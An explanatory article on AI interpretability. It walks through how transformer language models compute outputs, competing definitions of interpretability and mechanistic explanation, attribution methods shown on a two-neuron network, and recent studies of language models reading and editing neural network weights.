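# Mechanistic and conceptual interpretability: what it means to translate an AI model's reasoning into human concepts

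## How a language model computes an answer

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained AI model arrives at its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability explains a model by its internal parts and the causal steps that produce its behaviour. Conceptual interpretability describes what a model represents in concepts people can use, whether or not anyone has traced those steps. Both start from a very large collection of numbers. Much of the current work concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

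A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical model that, given the words "So long and thanks for", assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce a sentence, the program picks one of these words, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. It answers a question the same way, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

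### From text to lists of numbers

Jurafsky and Martin trace a user's chat question, "Who wrote The Origin of Species?", through a language model step by step. Before the model runs, the chat software puts a standing instruction in front of the question, telling the assistant to be helpful and to answer concisely and correctly. The software then splits the combined text into tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and each model has a fixed list of them, called its vocabulary. Here the instruction, the question and the markers that separate them come to 29 tokens. Most of the words are single tokens, but "concisely" is split into three. Every token has an index number. "Origin" is 54336, and both occurrences of "and" in the instruction are 326.

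An index number is only a place in a list, so 326 contains no information about what "and" means or how people use it. The model therefore replaces each index number with a row from a large table. The row is a list of numbers called an embedding, and tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. The length of the rows depends on the model. The smallest model described in detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and uses 4,096 numbers for each, so this table alone holds about 524 million numbers.

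The numbers in the table are weights. A weight is a number, fixed by training, that sets how strongly one part of the network affects another. An activation is a number the network computes while processing a particular input. If the question changes from Darwin's book to *Frankenstein*, the weights stay the same but many activations change. When people ask why a model gave a particular answer, they are asking about the activations that the weights produced from that prompt.

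### What happens in the layers

The table gives 29 lists of numbers, one for each token position. Each list is the starting state of what researchers call the residual stream at that position. The model then passes these lists through a stack of layers (32 in the smallest Llama 3 model). Each layer takes numbers from the residual stream, computes something from them and adds the result back in.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out this way of viewing the transformer, the network design that nearly all language models use, in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They compare the residual stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and all the layers pass information to one another through it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the residual stream is the only channel between components in different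 layers and at different positions. Researchers can therefore look in the residual stream for what one part of the model passed on to a later part.

Elhage and colleagues consider a model with no layers. Such a model would predict the next token from the current token alone, so the best it could learn is which tokens tend to follow which, for example that "Obama" often comes after "Barack". In the Darwin prompt, the last token is the closing quotation mark together with the question mark. A model without layers would have to predict the answer from that punctuation, and would make the same prediction for every book. To answer correctly, a model has to bring information from "wrote", "Origin" and "Species" to the position where the answer will appear.

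Each layer contains several attention heads, small units that move information from earlier positions to later ones, and never the reverse in this kind of model. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in a draft of their textbook, explain the need for attention with the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", where "it" could turn out to mean the chicken or the road. In their illustration, the attention computation at "it" draws most heavily on the positions of "chicken" and "road", so the list of numbers at "it" carries information from both.

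The arithmetic of a single head runs as follows. Using its own weights, the head computes three shorter lists from the residual stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it compares the query at *i* with the key at each position *j* up to and including *i*. The comparison multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives one score per position:

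score(*i*, *j*) = (query at *i* · key at *j*) / √*d*

where *d* is the length of the query and key lists, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing too large. A further step turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. The head then takes the value lists, mixes them in proportion to these shares, multiplies the mixture by one more table of weights and adds the result to the residual stream at position *i*. The literature calls the shares "attention weights", which is unfortunate, because they are activations and differ from one prompt to the next. Elhage and colleagues stress that the computation separates into two parts. The queries and keys settle which positions the head draws on, and the values settle what it carries away from them. Knowing that a head drew on "Species" leaves open which of the 4,096 numbers there mattered.

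The other half of each layer, the feedforward block, works on one position at a time. Its units are neurons. In the simplest design a neuron multiplies each number in the residual stream by a weight of its own, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero:

activation = max(0, *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₄₀₉₆*s*₄₀₉₆)

Here the *s* values are the numbers in the residual stream and the *w* values are the neuron's incoming weights. Each neuron also has a list of outgoing weights, which the block multiplies by the neuron's activation and adds to the residual stream, so a neuron with an activation of zero contributes nothing. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the incoming weights as a pattern detector and the outgoing weights as the content that a match adds. The Llama 3 models replace the cut-off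 at zero with a smoother function that uses a second set of incoming weights, but the incoming and outgoing weights have the same roles. The smallest of these models has 14,336 neurons in each layer. In total, it has about 459,000 neurons and 1,024 attention heads.

Neurons are not labelled, so researchers have to investigate whether single neurons correspond to anything a person would recognise, or whether the meaningful units, which they call features, are spread across many neurons.

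### From the last list back to a word

According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, the residual stream at the last position starts out encoding little more than the identity of the current token, but by the final layer the next token can be read from it directly. The model does this with another table of weights, the unembedding matrix, which turns the 4,096 numbers into one score for each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

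Scores can be any size, positive or negative, so a function called softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divides each result by their total. Suppose a vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 5 for "Charles", 3 for "The" and 0 for "banana". The powers are about 148.4, 20.1 and 1, which add up to 169.5, so the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.006. "Charles" scores two points higher than "The", which makes it about seven times as probable. Attention heads use the same function to turn their scores into shares.

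For the real prompt, Jurafsky and Martin expect "Charles", or perhaps "The", to have a high probability. The software picks a token, usually the most probable or one close to it, and appends it. The model then computes scores for the next token. If the software picked "Charles", "Darwin" should now score high. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response.

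Every component only adds to the residual stream, so the score for "Charles" can be split into a sum. Ferrando and colleagues write this sum with one term for the original embedding, one for each attention head in each layer and one for each feedforward block. For the smallest Llama 3 model, the sum has 1,057 terms. The model also rescales the residual stream before each block and before the final scoring, but the split is exact once the last rescaling factor is held fixed. The terms include only direct contributions. A head in layer 3 may add almost nothing directly to the score for "Charles" and still affect it a great deal, because the neurons in layer 20 depend on what the head added to the stream.

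### Where the weights come from

Engineers choose the number of layers, the length of the lists and the form of the calculations, but not the weights, which begin as more or less random numbers. During pretraining, the model processes enormous amounts of text and predicts the next token at each position. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token. For each weight, it works out which direction of small change would have made the correct token more probable, then moves the weight slightly that way. The Llama Team repeated this over about 15 trillion tokens.

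Pretraining alone produces a poor assistant. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early failure in which a model, asked to translate "The small dog" into French, produced an English sentence about a small dog crossing the road. This was a reasonable continuation of the text but useless to the person asking. Developers therefore train the model further on instructions with good responses, on pairs of responses that people or other models have ranked, and on problems whose answers a program can check. All these stages adjust the same weights. After training, the weights are fixed, and a conversation changes only the activations.

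No one writes a rule such as "if the question asks who wrote a book, find the author's name" into a language model. If the model has a mechanism that fits this description, training produced it, and it exists only as a pattern in the weights. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) states that models "aren't programmed directly by humans". They learn their own strategies, which developers cannot simply read off afterwards. An engineer puzzled by ordinary software can read its source code and comments, but no such record exists of what a network has learned, even at the company that trained it.

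### A network with two neurons

A much smaller network shows what a successful explanation might look like. It has two inputs, *x* and *y*, and two neurons of the simple kind described above:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x* − *y*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *y* − *x*)

output = *h*₁ + *h*₂

A person chose the network's six weights by hand. The first neuron multiplies *x* by 1 and *y* by −1, the second multiplies *x* by −1 and *y* by 1, and the output adds the two activations with a weight of 1 each.

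If *x* is 5 and *y* is 3, the first neuron computes 5 − 3 = 2, so its activation is 2. The second computes 3 − 5 = −2, which is negative, so its activation is 0. The output is 2 + 0 = 2. If *x* is 3 and *y* is 5, the first neuron computes −2 and its activation is 0, the second neuron's activation is 2, and the output is still 2. Whenever the inputs differ, one neuron's activation equals the difference between them and the other's is 0. If the inputs are equal, both activations are 0.

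In short, the network computes the distance between the two numbers. Anyone who has that description can tell that 1,000 and 998 will give 2 without working through the formulas. The word "distance" doesn't appear in the formulas; the reader supplied it after seeing that a familiar idea fits what the network does for every pair of inputs.

The same feat is much harder with a real model, if only because of its size.

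| | Two-neuron network | Smallest Llama 3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 6 | about 8 billion |
| Neurons | 2 | about 459,000 |
| Attention heads | none | 1,024 |
| Output | one number | 128,000 scores |
| Time to read the weights at one per second | 6 seconds | about 250 years |

Eight billion weights is modest by current standards. Jurafsky and Martin put the range at under a billion to many trillions, and reading a single trillion at one per second would take more than 31,000 years. The weights are fixed, but the model also computes neuron activations that differ from prompt to prompt. For a 29-token prompt, the smallest Llama 3 model computes about 13 million of them before the first word of its answer appears.

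Meta has published the weights of the Llama 3 models, so anyone with suitable hardware can run one and record every activation. *Transformer Explainer* (2024) lets a visitor type a sentence in a web browser and watch the operations that GPT-2, an older and smaller model, uses to turn it into probabilities for the next token. A patient person could in principle check every multiplication between "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" and "Charles" and find no mistake. But this would not produce a label like "distance" for any of the numbers, and the person would need something more than the numbers to explain why the model gave that answer.

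## What interpretability means and what counts as a factor behind an output

Many researchers would say that a model lacks interpretability if people can follow its arithmetic but cannot explain its answer. However, they define interpretability in different ways, so the same model can be interpretable under one definition but not another.

### Competing definitions

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that machine-learning researchers used "interpretability" for several distinct properties and rarely specified which. Some of these are forms of what Lipton calls transparency, which requires more than being able to inspect the model's numbers. A model is simulatable if a person could work through every calculation from the input and weights in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically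 transparent if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution. Lipton distinguishes these from post-hoc explanations, such as a written justification or a list of similar cases, which can be informative about a trained model without revealing how it works.

A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, is the standard example of an interpretable system. Lipton accepts that its training is algorithmically transparent. But nobody can simulate a linear model with many thousands of inputs, and if engineers have heavily processed the inputs, the weights no longer correspond to anything a person would recognise. Weights on simple inputs can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy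 and weak immunity, presumably because vulnerable people are more likely to get the vaccine. Lipton concludes that a claim about interpretability means little until its author picks a definition.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to ...". They think people need it when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. For example, no one can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail, so engineers would like to check its reasoning as well as its test results. A machine that sorts post by postal code needs no explanation, either because its mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that it works.

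This definition doesn't rule out explanations that are easy to follow but wrong. "The network subtracts *y* from *x*" is as easy to understand as "the network computes the distance between *x* and *y*", and for the inputs (5, 3) both give the correct output of 2. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose tests that would distinguish them. In forward simulation, a person uses the explanation to predict the model's output for a new input, whether or not that output is right. For (3, 5), the subtraction explanation predicts −2, but the two-neuron network outputs 2. In counterfactual simulation, the person says what change to the input would produce a different output. The distance explanation passes both tests, but it would also pass them for a network that worked quite differently, such as one that identified the larger and smaller numbers and then subtracted. A person can therefore do well on these tests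 without knowing how the network computes its output.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, instead separate explanation from understanding. One of their examples is a network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. They argue that a list of all its weights and connections, together with the numbers in the image, explains a classification because the output can be deduced from them. A more complex explanation is harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. A person interprets an explanation by using it to produce another that is easier to understand. On this account, the formulas of the two-neuron network explain its output, and "distance" is an interpretation of them.

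It also follows that eight billion weights and a 29-token prompt explain the output "Charles". Erasmus and colleagues accept this kind of consequence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) partly agree in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They count the full trace of a computation as an explanation, and even as a formal proof that this input gives this output, but call it trivial because it is neither concise nor illuminating. *Axe the X in XAI*, a reply to Erasmus and colleagues, rejects their premise, arguing that standard philosophical accounts of explanation do not apply to deep networks as they do to natural phenomena. Much of this dispute is about how to use the word "explanation". The Erasmus proposal is useful because it correctly identifies the problem. People who cannot explain a language model's answer have plenty of information but lack a shorter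 version of it that is still true.

The term "interpretability" has no settled definition. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, describes interpretation as relating a model's output to the system's purpose and its users' goals. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, use "interpretability" for understanding a system's internal workings and "explainability" for understanding its outputs. A developer could therefore meet one definition of interpretability without meeting the other.

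### What makes an explanation mechanistic

The word "mechanistic" has a similar problem. Chris Olah, a researcher then at OpenAI, introduced the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to set his group's work apart from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four meanings that have since come into use:

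- research that finds the causal mechanisms leading from input to output inside a network;
- any research that describes a model's internals;
- any research by the community that grew up around Olah's work;
- any interpretability research at all.

Two of these concern what researchers do, and two concern who they are. A study reporting that certain activations tend to be high when the input is in French would meet the second description but not the first, because it establishes a correlation but doesn't show whether those activations affect anything.

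Saphra and Wiegreffe's example of a mechanistic explanation involves a model that reads "ABABA" and predicts "B". Attention heads called induction heads locate an earlier "A" and, with the help of other heads, draw on the token that came after it. Some researchers want a stricter standard, requiring an explanation to cover the whole causal path from input to output. Most early work in the field would not meet this standard. The induction-head account does not meet it either, because it leaves out how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it gets from the earlier "B" to a prediction.

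Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation mechanistic if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable, regardless of who did the research.

A *model-level* explanation is about the network, not the software around it. Suppose a model gives "Charles" a probability of 0.88 and "The" a probability of 0.12, and the software randomly picks "The". A model-level explanation would cover why the network gave "The" a probability of 0.12, but not why the software picked it.

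An explanation is *ontic* if it refers to things that really exist in the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of someone who says that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation is causal but not ontic, because the aether doesn't exist.

A *causal-mechanistic* explanation goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "All metals expand when heated" is a true law that applies to a hot metal rod, but it doesn't describe the steps by which the rod expands. The mechanistic explanation is that heat makes the atoms vibrate more vigorously, which increases the average spacing between them and lengthens the rod. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also exclude statements of purpose ("the heart exists to pump blood") and bare correlations, such as the one between shark attacks and ice cream sales.

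*Falsifiable* means that the explanation makes predictions that a test could show to be wrong.

By this standard, "the network computes the distance between its inputs" is a conceptual explanation rather than a mechanistic one. It is about the network and easy to test, but it contains no steps. A mechanistic explanation would be that the first neuron computes how far *x* exceeds *y*, the second computes how far *y* exceeds *x*, the cut-off at zero replaces any negative result with zero, and the output adds the two results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place research that produces conceptual explanations outside mechanistic interpretability, and say they do not mean this as a criticism.

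In practice, each kind of explanation needs something from the other. The mechanistic version above uses the concept of one number exceeding another, and without a concept like that it would only be the formulas again. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka include this need for human concepts in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, which they describe as studying a network's inner computations and "translating them into human-understandable algorithms". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point to a confusion that comes from mixing the two kinds of explanation. Researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside a model and for the thing in the world that the pattern represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Conceptual work is mostly about what a model represents, while mechanistic work has to show how one internal pattern affects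 the next.

The requirement that an explanation refer to real things is the hardest of the four to apply. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true set of parts. Biologists explain the same animal by its organs, cells or molecules, and none of these levels is more real than the others. An explanation can also be mechanistic without being correct. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) that two research teams produced apparently valid but mutually inconsistent mechanistic explanations of the same model.

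### Causes, reasons and contrasts

On a simpler definition, interpreting a model means tracing the factors behind its output. These factors could be parts of the input, examples in the training data or parts of the network. Training examples shape the weights, the weights and the prompt determine the activations, and the activations determine the output. Because these are stages of one process, a researcher could attribute an entire output to the words of the prompt, and also attribute all of it to the attention heads and neurons, without contradiction.

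Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences on how people explain things. Miller takes interpretability to be "the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision". On one common account of causation, an event is a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. When the two-neuron network receives (5, 3) and outputs 2, the values of *x* and *y* are both causes by this test, because changing either one to 4 would have made the output 1. The second neuron's activation of zero is also a cause, because the output would have been 3 if that activation had been 1. Five of the six weights are causes too, because some change to each would have altered the output. The exception is the second neuron's outgoing weight, which multiplies an activation of zero. In a language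 model, the list of causes would run to billions, and having all of it would not help an observer understand the output.

People deal with this by selecting among the causes. Miller notes that the causes of any physical event go back to the Big Bang, yet most adults can tell a child why a bouncing ball eventually stops. A contrast usually guides the selection. Someone who asks why something happened normally wants to know why it happened instead of an alternative they had in mind, which Miller calls the foil. He imagines a program that identifies arthropods in images and labels one of them a spider. If the user asks why it is not a beetle, the answer is that it has eight legs and beetles have six. The number of legs doesn't explain why the program didn't label it an octopus, which is because the program can only choose among arthropods. *Explainable AI* (2017) adds that a contrastive question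 is often easier to answer, because it requires only the difference between two cases and not every cause of either.

The same is true of a language model's answer. Its score for "Charles" is a sum of contributions from every attention head and feedforward block. If someone asks why the model preferred "Charles" to "The", any part that adds the same amount to both scores can be ignored, because the ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the difference between the scores. The remaining contributions probably relate to whether the reply opens with a name or a full sentence. If the question is why "Charles" and not "Jane", the parts that carry information about who wrote the book are more likely to matter. The question "Why did it say Charles?" doesn't specify an alternative, so two researchers could give different correct answers to it.

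A cause is also different from a reason. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguishes between "why" meaning "how come?" and "why" meaning "what for?". Planets are round because of physics and not for any purpose, while ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to roll. The weights of −1 in the two-neuron network have a purpose, since a person chose them to make the network compute a distance. A weight in a trained language model has a "how come" answer in the history of its training, but no designer had a purpose for that particular number.

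People also use "reason" for a consideration that supports a conclusion, and the cause of an output may not be a reason in this sense. Lipton describes a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as safer than others. Those patients had died less often in the training data because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Asthma caused the model to lower its estimate, but it was no reason to give a patient less care. A stated reason may also not be the cause. Lipton mentions admissions decisions that officials justified by qualities such as "leadership", when the actual cause was often racial or gender discrimination. Finding the factors behind an output identifies its causes, but judging whether they were good reasons is a separate task.

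### Dividing an output among its inputs

Attribution, the most common way to put numbers on factors, divides responsibility for an output among inputs, training examples or internal parts. For inputs, the simplest version uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. At (5, 3) the gradient of the two-neuron network is 1 for *x* and −1 for *y*. Many saliency maps are gradients of this kind, with one number for each pixel. Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. The two-neuron network has the same problem, since both of its gradients change sign between (5, 4.9) and (5, 5.1).

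Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a method called integrated gradients that looks beyond a single point. The user picks a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method follows a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and averages the gradient along the way. With a baseline of (*x*₀, *y*₀), the share of *x* is

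IG(*x*) = (*x* − *x*₀) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*/∂*x* d*α*

where the program evaluates the gradient at each point (*x*₀ + *α*(*x* − *x*₀), *y*₀ + *α*(*y* − *y*₀)) as *α* goes from 0 to 1. For the input (5, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), these points are (5*α*, 3*α*). The first number is larger than the second all the way along, so only the first neuron is active, and the gradient stays at 1 for *x* and −1 for *y*. The shares are 5 × 1 = +5 for *x* and 3 × (−1) = −3 for *y*.

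Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a team among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, developed a widely used version for machine learning. The method switches inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and records how much each switch changes the output. Since the order matters, it averages over all possible orders. For *n* inputs, the share of input *i* is

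*φ*(*i*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other inputs, and *v*(*S*) is the output when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the rest stay at the baseline.

Two inputs can be switched in only two orders. The network outputs 0 at (0, 0), 5 at (5, 0), 3 at (0, 3) and 2 at (5, 3). If *x* switches first, the output rises by 5, and then *y* lowers it by 3. If *y* switches first, the output rises by 3, and then *x* lowers it by 1. The average for *x* is (5 − 1) / 2 = 2, and the average for *y* is (−3 + 3) / 2 = 0.

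One method gives +5 and −3, and the other gives 2 and 0. Both pairs add up to the output, 2, and both calculations are correct. They differ because Shapley values use the output at (0, 3), where the second neuron is active, while no input on the straight line from (0, 0) to (5, 3) activates that neuron.

The choice of baseline matters just as much. The network outputs 0 whenever its two inputs are equal, so any equal pair could be the baseline for the question "why 2 and not 0?"

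| Baseline | Output at baseline | Integrated gradients (*x*, *y*) | Shapley values (*x*, *y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | +5, −3 | 2, 0 |
| (3, 3) | 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| (5, 5) | 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

The methods agree in the last two rows because only one input differs from the baseline, so they all attribute the whole change in output to that input. But the input is different in each row. With (3, 3) as the baseline, the output is 2 because *x* is higher, and with (5, 5) it is 2 because *y* is lower. Both explanations are true, but reporting only that "*y* contributed nothing" omits the baseline on which that claim depends.

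None of these pairs of numbers describes the rule. A reader who saw +5 and −3 might guess that the network subtracts *y* from *x*, and would be wrong about (3, 5). A reader who saw 2 and 0 might guess that *y* has no effect, and would predict 2 for (5, 4), where the network outputs 1. Both readers would fail what Doshi-Velez and Kim call a forward simulation test, which anyone told that the network outputs the distance between *x* and *y* would pass.

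### How much an attribution can support

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proved that this problem is general. Its main result covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output, and linear if, roughly, the shares for a sum of functions are the sums of the shares for each function. For classes of models as flexible as neural networks, such methods can do no better than random guessing when someone uses the shares to infer how the output would respond to a change in an input.

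A case with a single input shows why. Three models might all output 0 for an input of 0 and 5 for an input of 5. With 0 as the baseline, a complete method has to give the input a share of 5 in all three. But past an input of 4, one model's output rises, another's stays flat and the third's falls, so an input of 6 gives outputs of 6, 5 and 4. The share of 5 doesn't distinguish between these models. The plain gradient, which is not complete, would do so, but only for small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs. For example, trying (5, 4) is enough to find out whether *y* matters at (5, 3).

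Attribution methods can reasonably be defended for a narrower purpose. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide up the difference between two outputs, and the theorem does not show that they do this badly. If a bank's model rejects a loan application, dividing up the gap between its score and that of a typical successful application could be informative, provided the bank says which application it used for comparison. But the applicant will probably read a large share for "income" as advice to earn more, and the theorem undermines this kind of inference. The defence therefore does not cover most of what people use these methods for. Miller makes the related point that human explanation involves not only identifying causes but also selecting from them and conveying the selection to someone.

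### Training examples and internal parts

Attribution to training data uses a different counterfactual, which is what the model would have done if it had learned from other examples. Retraining a large model without each example in turn would take far too much computation. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a statistical technique that uses gradients from the finished model to estimate the effect of giving one example slightly more weight. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used it to rank five million pretraining documents by their influence on two models' answers. For factual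 questions, the influential documents often contained the answer and varied from one question to the next. For mathematical problems, the same documents tended to influence many questions of the same type, and they often demonstrated a method, such as in worked steps or code. This is evidence that the models had learned procedures as well as memorised answers, but it does not describe the procedures. The counterfactual also has no single answer because, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, training involves chance and the same data can produce different models. They propose asking how a change in the data would shift the whole range of models that training might produce.

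Attributing an output to internal parts seems like the most direct way to find a mechanism, and it is easy for the two-neuron network. The output is the sum of the two activations, so at (5, 3) the first neuron contributes 2 and the second contributes 0. These numbers are exact and require no baseline, but they could wrongly suggest that the second neuron is useless. Deleting it would leave the output at 2 for (5, 3) but change it to 0 for (3, 5).

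## Why visible mathematics does not give understanding

Meta has published every weight of the Llama 3 models, yet people often cannot say why one of them gave a particular answer. A short argument explains how both can be true:

1. To understand a computation is to have a description that one can use on cases one has not run.
2. The full list of weights and operations only lets a person rerun the computation.
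3. So the full list does not give a person understanding.

To "use" a description has to mean using it in place of the network. A person with the full list can work out how the model would answer any new question, but only by doing billions of multiplications, which amounts to running the model. The description "distance", by contrast, can replace the formulas of the two-neuron network.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording make a similar argument about networks that recognise images or play Go. Researchers can inspect every weight and activation in such a network, but Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who can explain how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had raised the same problem for artificial networks whose wiring, learning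 rule and entire training history are available. The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each premise needs qualifying.

### Small networks and simple tasks

A reader needs little more than the list of weights to understand the two-neuron network. Anyone who sees *x* − *y* next to *y* − *x* soon thinks of a distance. The second premise is therefore false for this network, and the difficulty of understanding a language model cannot simply be that weights are the wrong thing to look at.

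The reader still adds the concept of distance. A person who could subtract but lacked that concept would have to keep recalculating. Readers can understand a list of weights if they can derive a shorter description from it. This usually gets harder as the list grows, but it is sometimes possible with a trained network. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes how Gonçalves and Welchman trained a network to judge relative depth from a pair of images, one for each eye. By following the size and sign of its weights, the researchers discovered that it mainly used negative weights to suppress false matches, although one would expect such a network to look for points that match.

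How hard a network is to understand depends on its task as well as its number of weights. Lillicrap and Kording point out that tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found comparable rules for Go. Even after generations of instructional books, any small set of rules leaves out a great deal that would improve a player's moves. Lillicrap and Kording expect image recognition to be more like Go, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from any rule. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and a network with the same knowledge has to store it somewhere. Even if every network has a short, readable description, a person who has only the weights does not have that description yet.

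### The training recipe as a short description

Lillicrap and Kording do think researchers understand neural networks in one respect. The architecture, the learning rule and the loss function (the formula that scores a network's errors) fit into a few pages of code, or fewer than 100 lines for an object recogniser. Students learn these recipes, and engineers adapt them to new problems. Someone who had an image classifier's weights but no idea how training works could do little with them beyond classifying images. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that neuroscientists, too, should ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

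The recipe meets the first premise's standard, but only as a description of training. It lets an engineer predict that the same code will learn to recognise birds if the training images are of birds. The engineer cannot tell from it whether a particular model will answer "Charles" or "Jane", because the same code trained on different data would produce a model that names a different author. Adding the data to the recipe removes this ambiguity, apart from chance effects in training, but then the description is no longer short. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens outnumber the weights of its smallest version by nearly 2,000 to one, and the only sure way to get from those tokens to an answer is to train the model and run it. Lillicrap and Kording accept that nobody can communicate the data in a way a listener would understand.

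Even the training process is not fully understood, though its code is short. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that training behaves like the complex systems of the natural sciences. Small differences in the starting weights can lead to very different networks, each update changes the conditions for the next, and all of this depends on the training data. Researchers with full access to a training run are still trying to explain phenomena such as grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has memorised its training examples.

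### Machines that read weights

The first premise leaves open who must be able to use the description. A list that is useless to a person might be enough for a reader with more patience and a better memory. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, published in November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT gave the raw weights of small networks to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, and asked in plain language what the networks did. One list held the 17,253 weights of a network that played Breakout, a game in which the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball at bricks. Astra had no tools and could not run the network, but it named the game with 99% confidence.

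*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports the results of all eight experiments. Astra named the right game for all four networks and the right shape for three small image generators. In four attempts, it failed to tell from weights alone which of two language models was a flatterer. After Astra changed 3.5% of the weights of a failing car controller, the car succeeded in all 1,024 test runs. With a Python session and a limited number of trial runs, Astra raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing 0.016% of the weights of the model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. It also wrote the weights of new networks from scratch, including one that scored 517 at a version of Breakout, compared with 25 for a network trained by trial and error.

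Part of understanding a system is being able to say what would happen if something changed, and the Qwen repair is strong evidence of that ability. Astra traced the model's repetition to a single activation pattern, and removing it cut the share of answers that hit the length limit from 93% to 33%. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, calls this a real result but notes that it removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability. The repaired controllers are less clear evidence. When Kundu repeated the study with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, every network the model repaired ended up following a standard textbook control rule. Opus could have installed that rule without knowing what was wrong with the original networks.

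Reading the weights was also easier than it sounds. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, confirmed that Astra named the games correctly in 12 out of 12 attempts and that its answers fell to chance when they shuffled the weights. But each input to these networks stands for one kind of object in one cell of the board. If an object never appears in a cell, the weights for that input keep their small starting values, so the sizes of the first layer's weights form a picture of the board. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, drew these pictures with three lines of code and thinks a person could name most of the games from them.

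Goworek and colleagues trained networks on their own games to test whether Astra could work out more than a game's layout. In their version of Whac-A-Mole, moles pop up in nine fixed holes. The player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the action "no-op", which does nothing in most games. Hitting a bad mole ends the game. In all three runs, Astra found the nine holes and named the game. However, it described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them, and it mistook the hitting action for one that the player avoids.

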